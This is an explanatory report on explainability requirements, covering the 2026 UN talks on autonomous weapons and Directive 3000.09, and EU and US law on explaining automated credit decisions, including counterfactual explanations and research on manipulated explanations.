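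In its January 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Defense Department, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This suits a heavy missile attack, when people cannot keep up, but Iraq fired few missiles. The board counted nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 coalition flights. If the batteries had mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, crews would have seen about 41 false missiles and nine real ones.

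The board wanted crews to have more involvement and control, which would mean new software, displays and training. It also blamed identification equipment that worked poorly and weak links between the batteries and the rest of the air defence network, so a better screen would have solved only part of the problem. The system gave the crew that shot down the Tornado a limited explanation, its classification of the object, but they had no good way of knowing how weak the evidence for that classification was.

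### Directive 3000.09

The Defense Department adopted Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012, after a working group led by Scharre had drafted it. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, as well as semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". To help operators make informed decisions, the 2012 version also requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", give them traceable feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

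A Patriot interface that met all three duties might have prevented the April shooting, because the unit would have known that readying the launchers also allowed them to fire. It would have helped less in the Tornado shooting, because the crew understood the system's output and had no reason to doubt it.

The January 2023 version keeps the interface duties almost unchanged. Most of its additions on transparency concern people other than the operator. Any AI in these weapons must comply with the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how engineers developed it, and for data sources and methods that others can audit. The new version also calls for technology and data that relevant personnel can explain. They would include the engineers and testers who decide whether a weapon is ready, long before an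 operator sees it.

Neither version defines "readily understandable" or sets a score that an interface must reach in user testing. Both require realistic testing, which should expose a bad interface, but tests can miss important failures, as Boeing's simulator sessions for the 737 MAX did. Certain weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, but a 2023 law requires it to notify the defence committees of changes. OpenAI still cited the January 2023 version in early 2026, in the contract terms it published for its work with the department.

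### From "understandable" interfaces to four disputed words

International talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others accept. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to write the "elements" of a possible instrument by 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group.

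The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft, states should promote accountability and reduce the risk of unintended attacks by providing "understandable human-machine interfaces", guidance and instructions for personnel, and training on what the autonomous functions can and cannot do in the expected conditions. States should also ensure that the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood", through testing, realistic simulations and training.

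The interface clause requires much less than the American one, because it leaves out feedback and procedures for switching functions off. A separate measure partly makes up for this by calling for weapons that people can deactivate in time, or that disable or destroy themselves. The clause caused little dispute, and the main change the United States proposed to the paragraph containing it was to mention automation bias in the opening words.

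The December draft did not require the weapon itself to be predictable, reliable, traceable or explainable. The chair restored all four terms during 2026, and the July draft report applied them to the weapon's operation and functioning. Before the last session, he suggested dropping the qualifier "adequate" and extending the requirement to the weapon's effects. The argument that followed on 2 September appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of unofficial automatic transcripts, and in the United Nations transcript for that afternoon. The table shows the positions of some of the main speakers.

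| Word | Wanted to keep it | Would accept it with a qualifier or other change | Reluctant or opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Peru, Spain, Ukraine | Türkiye, France, Australia, Singapore, Japan, Britain, India, United Arab Emirates | Russia, United States |
| Reliable | Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland, Peru, Ukraine | Türkiye, India, United Arab Emirates, and the United States as something for tests to assess | |
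| Traceable | Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Peru, Spain | France, Singapore, Japan, and Britain if tied to explainability | Russia, United States, India, United Arab Emirates |
| Explainable | Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Peru, Spain | France, Australia, Singapore, Japan, Britain | Russia, United States, India, United Arab Emirates |

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted all four words. Both took part as observers and had no vote.

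The governments that wanted the qualifier "adequately" or "sufficiently" were mostly thinking of machine learning. Türkiye said that absolute predictability is an unrealistic standard for a system that learns, and that an unqualified clause could require a guarantee nobody can give for any complex machine, including one run by people. France added that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary. Australia proposed judging adequacy by whether the weapon is predictable and explainable enough to inform the human judgement that keeps its use lawful. Without such a test, each army would decide for itself when it had done enough.

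Russia objected that nobody had settled what predictability, traceability and explainability mean or how an army would apply them. It offered to help define the terms but would not accept them undefined. India was willing to work on "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "traceable" and "explainable" because they do not come from the law of armed conflict, lack a common interpretation and have unclear consequences for weapon design. The United States went further and said that the law of armed conflict contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon. It proposed tying the paragraph to the existing rules on attacks and using tests to assess reliability. Its own directive requires more understanding than that, but the directive is a policy that Washington can change, and the American delegation did not want a UN text to present good practice as law.

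The British delegate said that in technical and policy documents "traceable" generally concerns the ability to track and reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the decision logic behind its outputs. Delegates could easily read the word instead as the ability to trace an attack back to a responsible person, which is roughly how the chair used it when he told Türkiye that such terms were there to help with individual accountability. Since the British sense is close to explainability, Britain suggested using only that word. It wanted a weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use.

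That proposal would have made investigations harder. Investigators need a record of what a weapon did on a particular night, and an army can give a good general explanation of how the weapon chooses targets without keeping one.

### The text adopted on 4 September

On the morning of 3 September the chair circulated a compromise. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so states would instead ensure that a weapon "can be understood", a phrase the United States had proposed the day before. The draft kept "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable" but dropped "explainable". In the United Nations record of that afternoon, Chile called the omission a cause for concern, and Stop Killer Robots said it did not understand why the word had been removed.

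A speaker from Nottingham University responded to the complaint that the terms were vague by proposing a definition for each. Traceability would mean recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Reliability would be the probability that the weapon functions correctly, and predictability the ability to anticipate its behaviour under foreseeable conditions of use. Explainability would mean understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under those conditions. These definitions are short enough for a treaty, and they show that the group could have resolved the lack of agreed definitions if it had had more than a day and a half left.

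The final negotiations were held largely in closed consultations among the treaty's parties. The chair stopped the clock, which let the meeting overrun while keeping its official date of 4 September, and the group adopted its report by consensus. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final version contains none of the four words. The organisation says that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions, but does not say which government asked for which deletion.

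The compromise wording survived. Presenting the report the following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair said that its measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". The December draft had said "are understood". A state could meet the newer wording with thorough test reports and a good manual even if the crew had not absorbed the manual, just as Patriot crews could have understood their system but did not.

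Austria said at the same meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, though it still considered the text a solid basis for negotiation. Britain and Russia welcomed the report. Russia repeated that existing law was enough and that states should choose their own methods of human control.

### Two more years of talks

The report went to the convention's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch had joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Governments instead gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the group will continue developing an instrument on how the law of armed conflict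 applies to these weapons, and will recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The article also cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS as reporting that the United States and Russia oppose binding rules.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. Stop Killer Robots, which counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty, said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. The General Assembly does not need consensus, so supporters could move the talks there,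 but the countries that build the most advanced weapons might not join the resulting treaty.

The new mandate leaves the four words open, and the experts can return to them in 2027. They will have to settle what an army needs to know before an attack, what a person can take in during one, and what investigators can establish afterwards.

### Predictable effects or explained decisions

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, obliges anyone planning an attack to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. Suppose a commander wants to send out a drone that will search ten kilometres of road for an hour and destroy any tank it finds. She has to judge beforehand what it is likely to hit and who else may be on the road. She can do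 this without an explanation for each strike. A drone that reliably attacks only tanks would serve her and the civilians better than one that often makes mistakes but can explain its decisions, even if nobody could say how the reliable one recognises a tank.

Putting predictability ahead of explainability has support in the law. Utrecht University's delegate, speaking also for an Asian institute for law and security, pointed out that the treaties do not list predictability as a separate requirement, but that the duties of precaution and proportionality presuppose that an attacker can foresee the effects. The December draft likewise prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Its practical measures include restricting the types of target and the area, duration and number of attacks, all of which make a weapon's effects easier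 to foresee without examining its software.

Pakistan's delegate gave the fullest reply, arguing that the four terms serve different purposes. A commander can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if its behaviour is predictable, and that judgement is meaningful only if the weapon then reliably behaves as predicted. Holding individuals to account and investigating what went wrong require traceability and explainability. The ICRC called the four terms "bridging concepts" between the law and the machine. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that, together with the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, they put the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks into practice.

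Explainability probably matters before an attack too, although Pakistan's division of labour gives it a role mainly afterwards. Test results hold for conditions like those of the test, and a war zone will differ. If engineers know that the drone identifies tanks by the outline of a turret and a gun, they can predict that it may attack a tracked excavator with its arm extended, and the commander can keep it away from building sites. If they know only that it was right in 98% of trials, they cannot tell her where it is likely to fail. For a weapon that has learned from data, understanding something of how it works may be the only way to predict its behaviour somewhere new. Britain's proposal allows for this use because it included the people who decide on development.

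In response to the complaint that these terms are foreign to the law of armed conflict, Ireland said that this law sets only a minimum standard. It noted that the convention's own protocol on mines contains technical specifications that the general law does not. That protocol limits how many remotely delivered anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Governments turned a general duty to protect civilians into a number that engineers could test, so they could in principle do the same for reliability. Explainability would be harder because no comparable measurement exists.

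The ICRC wants limits on what autonomous weapons may target, even when the weapons are predictable. In its working paper, the ICRC proposes banning those that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus that has carried soldiers may be a lawful target for a while, but it may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes. People's status can change even faster. A weapon that attacked everyone carrying a rifle would be quite predictable, but it would kill soldiers who were trying to surrender. Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on weapons that target people, partly because biased data could lead them to misidentify some groups more often than others.

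Under the ICRC's rule, an army would need less explanation of each weapon's decisions, because a warship is hard to mistake for anything else and does not quickly become a civilian object. The rule appeared in earlier drafts, but the chair had removed it by July. Governments that find explainability impractical might have reason to reconsider the rule, since it would reduce the number of cases that need an explanation.

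### How much a person can take in during an attack

Another objection is that explanations take too long to be useful. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, and a ship defending itself against a sea-skimming missile may have much less. Nobody can evaluate an explanation of a neural network's reasoning in that time. When the system has correctly identified a threat and the crew must fire to survive, a long explanation could even do harm by delaying them.

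The proposals in Geneva did not require weapons to show operators detailed reasons during an engagement, so this argument, though sound, does not count against them. The Nottingham definition of explainability concerns how well people understand a weapon under foreseeable conditions of use, and they can gain that understanding in testing and training. Stop Killer Robots likewise refers to an adequate functional understanding, enough for users to limit what the weapon does. The weapons under discussion also identify, select and attack targets without an operator's involvement, so for many of them nobody would be reading an explanation at the moment of the strike.

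Because operators may have to stop an active weapon, they still need a display that shows plainly that the weapon is active, where it is and what it is about to attack. Directive 3000.09 requires this feedback on status. For a system like the Patriot, it would also be worth showing how strong the evidence for a classification is. A message such as "Probable missile, no identification reply, weak match" takes a second or two to read. Experiments would have to test whether this information leads crews to fire at fewer friendly aircraft without letting more missiles through, and the result may depend on how often real attacks occur.

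If an operator has only a few seconds to approve each target and no means of checking it, the approval adds little protection, however understandable the interface is. Human control then depends on the conditions under which the military switches the system on. An automatic mode may be reasonable on a warship under missile attack but unreasonable in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, as it was in 2003.

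### Records and accountability

Traceability is meant to help investigators establish who, if anyone, is responsible for an unlawful or mistaken strike. Without a record of what the drone's sensors detected, how the software classified it and what limits the commander had set, they cannot tell whether the commander broke the law, the manufacturer sold a defective product or the weapon met an unforeseeable situation. The drafts state that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, but a court needs evidence to hold a person responsible. Brazil called traceability and explainability fundamental to accountability for this reason.

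Türkiye thought the law was less settled than this implies. It doubted that courts could yet determine which individual is criminally responsible when a weapon selects its own target, and it asked for softer wording on individual accountability. Records would not resolve that question, because even a complete log may show that everyone acted reasonably and civilians still died. Investigators could at least use the records to distinguish such cases from those in which someone ignored a warning.

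Governments had other reasons to be wary. Russia saw the paragraph requiring effective internal mechanisms for investigating violations as interference in domestic affairs, and the United States said it turned good practice into an obligation. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record before joining the consensus on 4 September that nothing in the report requires states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Armies also have good reason to keep logs from an enemy, who could use them to learn how a weapon recognises its targets.

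Those worries mostly concern who sees the records. The December draft mentioned only internal mechanisms, so a state could keep full logs and share them only with its own investigators. That would protect secrets, but victims and foreign governments would have to trust an army's account of its own mistake, much as American regulators had to rely on Cruise's first reports of its accident in San Francisco.

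Utrecht University's delegate proposed a way to keep the substance of "predictable", "reliable", "explainable" and "traceable" even if the words themselves were removed. The delegate argued that the rest of the draft already covered predictability in the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects, reliability in the paragraphs on testing and bias, and explainability in the duty to ensure that weapons are understood. Traceability was the least covered, so the delegate proposed adding that states should keep records, such as operational logs, sufficient to recount and review how a weapon functioned. The next day the chair cut the paragraph on investigations to its essentials, to avoid dictating internal matters. If the Utrecht analysis is right, removing "traceable" from the final text was a greater loss than removing the other three words, because nothing else in the report clearly covers traceability.

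The convention's protocol on mines sets a precedent for such a duty by requiring armies to record where they lay mines and to hand over the information when the fighting ends. A drone that explodes on its target, however, destroys any data stored on board. Its log survives only if it transmits the data before impact, and an enemy can prevent that by jamming its radio link. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because they can keep working when jamming cuts them off from their operators, so the attacks in which no human could intervene may also be the ones that leave the poorest records. An army could still keep the test results, the software version, and the target types and limits of area and time that the commander set before launch. Investigators could judge the commander's decision from those records.

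## Credit scores: the right to an explanation of an automated decision

In the European Union, a company whose software refuses someone a loan must explain the refusal if that person asks. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, but lawyers disagreed about whether it created this duty until the EU's highest court confirmed in February 2025 that it did.

A credit score is a numerical estimate of how likely someone is to pay what they owe. Agencies calculate scores from personal records and sell them to banks, phone companies and other businesses. An applicant refused by a company needs to know why, whether the company's data about her are right, and what she can do about the refusal. Neither training nor a better display would help her, because she does not operate the software.

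### What the regulation provides

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, deals with automated decisions in several places. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision, but the article does not mention an explanation.

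Articles 13, 14 and 15 require a company that makes such automated decisions to disclose this and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with their significance and expected consequences for the person. Article 13 applies when the company collects data from the person directly, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks.

Only Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, mentions an explanation. It says the safeguards should include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty on its own.

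### The dispute over whether the right exists

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would in effect create a "right to explanation". They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction, so that a person could tell which factors counted most, or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority. They expected neural networks to be hard to explain in this way, and saw the right as a reason to design models that people can understand.

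Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with a paper arguing that no such right exists in the GDPR. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general, which a company can do before any decision, and giving the reasons for a particular decision, which it can do only afterwards. Article 22 doesn't mention explanations, and the omission looked deliberate because the European Parliament's 2014 draft had put a right to an explanation in the article itself, while the final text left it in the recital. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to give information when they collect or obtain the data, usually before there is a decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, so they read it as covering the same general information. They concluded that the regulation gave people a limited "right to be informed".

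Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year that this reading gave too little weight to the word "meaningful". They argued that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and should at least enable her to exercise her rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation could be separated. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, someone who knows how it works and what data it used about her can work out why it refused her.

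Wachter and colleagues described the drafting history accurately, and Article 22 contains no right to an explanation. But on their narrow reading, people could hardly have used their right to contest a refusal of credit. The Court of Justice of the European Union later relied on much the same argument as Selbst and Powles.

### When a score is itself a decision

Germany's main credit agency, SCHUFA, argued that the rules on automated decisions did not apply to it because it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A woman identified as OQ had been refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their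 weights as trade secrets. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether the rules applied to SCHUFA.

The judges had to decide whether producing the score met the conditions of Article 22. They read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The judges ruled that a score is itself an automated decision when the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

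They also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not obtain the logic behind her score from either company. SCHUFA would not have made a decision, and the bank generally does not know how the agency calculates the score.

The judgment also affects whether scoring is lawful. According to the court, Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, even if the person affected does not invoke the prohibition. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German law on scoring could serve as an exception, because it regulated how businesses use scores, not how agencies produce them. The German government drafted a new law in 2024, but parliament did not pass it before the early election of February 2025.

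Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) noted that the SCHUFA judgment was the court's first interpretation of Article 22. The reasoning could apply well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that Hamburg's data protection authority compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for people on the day of the judgment. An employer that rejects almost everyone a ranking program places low may be in the same position as the banks that followed SCHUFA's scores.

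Companies can still avoid the rules by involving a person in the decision. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out that the GDPR's rights to access and explanation apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, which they think excludes the vast majority of AI systems in use. They suspect that companies sometimes claim to have a "human in the loop" when the person has no real effect. Courts can sometimes prevent this. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had little more than a symbolic role in deactivating some drivers' accounts, and under the SCHUFA judgment a credit agency can't avoid the rules by leaving the final decision to a bank that merely follows its score. But if a loan officer really reconsiders each case, the GDPR right to an explanation does not apply, even if the score influenced her heavily. Article 86 of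 the EU AI Act is meant to cover some of these decisions.

### What the company has to explain

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the EU, began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court instead, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more.

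In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. The agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain her score. It had also given her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the phone company had refused her for poor credit standing. When she tried to enforce the ruling, the city of Vienna held that the agency had already done enough, even though it had given her no further information since the ruling, so she sued again.

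An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what CK should receive, including the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had given under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union compared translations of "meaningful information" in Article 15 of the GDPR. It found that the Dutch and Portuguese versions suggest usefulness and the Romanian one relevance, while the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It also considered the purpose of the right to this information, which is to let people express their views on an automated decision and contest it. Reading Article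 15 together with Recital 71, the court held that the article gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of its result.

The explanation must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. For a score like CK's, a national court could accept a statement of how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency's actual assessment of CK differed from the one it sent her, it had to explain the difference.

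A short explanation in plain words is easier for applicants to understand but harder for them to check. With the expert's list, a specialist acting for CK could have recalculated her score. With only the short explanation, she can still correct wrong data, because a separate part of Article 15 entitles her to see it, but she has to trust the company's account of how it used the data. The court put intelligibility ahead of independent checking. That is reasonable for most applicants, since very few would hire a specialist, but it means somebody else has to verify the explanations.

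The ruling on trade secrets partly provides for an outside check of a credit agency's explanation against its method. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's public summary, says the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the judges held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an answer would reveal secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An agency that wants to protect its method must therefore show it to an official who can compare it with what the agency told the applicant. But this check happens only if the agency claims secrecy or someone complains.

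### Enforcement and the plan to rewrite Article 22

Regulators and national courts have begun to apply the two judgments. In 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it had automatically refused credit card applications from people with good credit standing and had not properly explained the refusals when they asked. In November 2025, more than seven years after OQ's complaint, the Wiesbaden court decided her case and found that SCHUFA had not told her enough about how it reached her score.

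The EU may soon amend the articles on which these cases depend. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a list of the circumstances in which companies may take one, as part of a package of changes to data laws called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, an automated decision could also be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank could then automate all its loan decisions, including those its staff could easily make. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*, the EU's data protection authorities said the changes needed clarification.

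The member states have been more cautious. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that their first compromise text appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22. A May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the governments, still worded the article as a right, but its preamble said that a company may automate a contract decision even if a human could make it. The preamble added that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

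A less noticed part of the package may matter more for explanations, which people request under Article 15. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection, which might include seeking evidence for a dispute with a bank. The authorities warned that such use should not automatically count as abuse, and the May draft instead required the company to show abusive intent.

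None of this is law yet, so the 2016 text still applies. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, notes that negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position. Its members tabled 1,840 amendments, according to Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?*, and the lead negotiators hoped for committee votes before February 2027.

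Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already relaxed its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may generally make significant decisions about people by automated means alone, as long as it tells them about the decision, lets them comment on it and contest it, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

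### "You would have been accepted if…"

The Luxembourg judges thought a company could satisfy the law by stating how different data would have changed the result. Such a statement resembles what researchers call a counterfactual explanation, which tells the applicant about a small change in her data that would have produced a different outcome. Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed the idea in 2017 with the computer scientist Chris Russell, as something useful that companies could offer whether or not the law required it. The company does not have to reveal the formula, and the method works even on a neural network that nobody can interpret, because it needs only the model's outputs.

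To find such a change, a computer searches for an altered applicant x′ who makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the altered applicant's score, y′ is the score she needs, and d(x, x′) is her distance from the real applicant x. The number λ sets how much weight the search gives to reaching y′. To compute the distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the size of the change in each factor by that factor's median absolute deviation, the typical gap between an applicant's value and the median value, and add up the results. The division makes changes in euros and years comparable.

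Suppose a lender uses the invented rule below and accepts anyone with at least 30 points. The last two columns compare the applicant with the average of people who narrowly passed.

| Factor | Rule | Applicant | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | 2 points per €1,000 | €30,000 | 60 | 82 | 22 |
| Time at address | 5 points per year | 3 years | 15 | 25 | 10 |
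| Share of card limit in use | minus 1 point per percentage point | 50% | −50 | −65 | none, 15 better |
| Missed payments in the past year | minus 15 points each | 1 | −15 | −12 | 3 |
| Total | | | 10 | 30 | 20 |

She needs 20 more points, and any of three single changes would provide them.

| Change | New score | Median absolute deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises to €40,000 | 30 | €8,000 | 1.25 |
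| Time at address rises to 7 years | 30 | 3 years | 1.33 |
| Card use falls to 30% | 30 | 25 points | 0.80 |

The smallest change that would reverse the decision is in card use, so the lender could truthfully tell her that it would have accepted her if she had used 30% of her card limit. It could also truthfully say that it refused her mainly because of her income, since that is where she falls furthest behind people who just passed, while she does better than they do on card use. The first explanation suggests paying off some debt, and the second suggests that she cannot afford the loan. Both follow from the same formula, which gives no basis for choosing between them.

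The lender can therefore pick the answer that suits it. A bank that expected a complaint about its use of addresses could always mention card use instead. Giving several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommended, would help. The court's requirement that people understand which of their data the company used also suggests that one counterfactual will often not be enough, since "30% of your card limit" gives no information about the other three factors.

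A counterfactual can also be true of the model but bad advice. Solon Barocas, Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out in 2020 that such explanations rest on an unstated assumption that a person can change one factor without affecting the others. If this applicant takes a job paying €40,000 in another city, her time at address drops to zero and she scores 15, so the lender refuses her again. They also warned that the model may change before a person reapplies. If the lender raises its pass mark to 35, she could make the suggested change and still fail.

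The explanation can also draw attention away from a mistake. Suppose the missed payment on the applicant's record belongs to someone with a similar name. Without it she would score 25 and still fail, so an explanation that gives only the nearest single change would leave it out. But once the lender corrected the record, she would need to reduce her card use only to 45%. She has to look at her data to find the error, so the right to see the data and the right to an explanation work best together.

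### American refusal notices

In the United States, Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop discrimination in lending, and in 1976 it required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. It is not enough to say that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.

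The duty to give reasons under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers more refusals than the GDPR does. It applies whether a loan officer, a points table or a neural network made the decision, so a lender cannot escape it by adding a human reviewer. A lender must at least tell a refused applicant that she can have the reasons, whereas under Article 15 she has to know to ask. But unlike the GDPR, the Act gives her no right to have a person reconsider the decision. It also covers only credit, although a separate law requires notices when employers, insurers and others act on a credit report.

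The notices also give little detail. Under the official commentary, a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it accepts more than one method of choosing them, including the comparison with people who barely passed. With that method, the woman in the example would probably receive a notice listing "income" and "length of residence". It would not tell her how much income she needed, or that reducing her card use would have been enough.

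In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), then the most active federal agency on the subject, said in a circular that lenders cannot use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for their decisions, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In a second circular in 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest item from its sample checklist when the real reason was something else. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit because of what she bought or where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

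Under new leadership, the bureau withdrew much of its guidance in May 2025, a total of 67 documents. A circular only states how the bureau interprets existing law, so withdrawing one does not change lenders' legal duty. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, other federal regulators supervise some lenders, and applicants can sue. But the bureau is now less likely to investigate whether the reasons are accurate, which applicants can hardly check themselves.

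### Gaming, false comfort and unfair rules

Lenders worry that explanations teach people to cheat. Suppose the woman in the example owes €1,000 on a card with a €2,000 limit. If her card company raises the limit to €3,400, her card use falls from 50% to 29% and she scores 31 points. The lender will now accept her, although her debt and income haven't changed. If many applicants got their limits raised, card use would stop predicting who repays.

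The risk of gaming is a sound reason not to publish the exact weight of a factor that people can change without becoming better borrowers, but it applies much less to the rest of the scoring rule. Someone who pays off debt or stops missing payments after reading an explanation has become a safer borrower. American credit agencies already share much of this information. For example, they have long advised consumers to keep their card use low. A lender worried about gaming can choose measures that are harder to manipulate, such as the total amount owed.

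Companies can manipulate explanations too, and applicants are less able to detect it. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed in 2020 how to fool two popular tools that estimate which factors drove a model's output. The tools feed the model many slightly altered, artificial inputs and track how its answers change. The researchers built a classifier that recognised these inputs. It based its answers on race for real people and on a harmless factor for the artificial inputs, so the tools often reported the harmless factor as the main one. Slack and others later found that developers can train a model to offer one group much easier counterfactuals than another while appearing fair in an audit. To catch this, a regulator needs access to the model and records of real decisions as well as the explanations.

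Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued more broadly in their 2017 article *Slave to the Algorithm?* that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need. Individuals mostly lack the time, money and expertise to use such rights, and relying on people to police algorithms creates what Edwards and Veale called a "transparency fallacy". CK's case supports their argument, since she won a final judgment in October 2019 but was still litigating over a €10 phone contract in February 2025.

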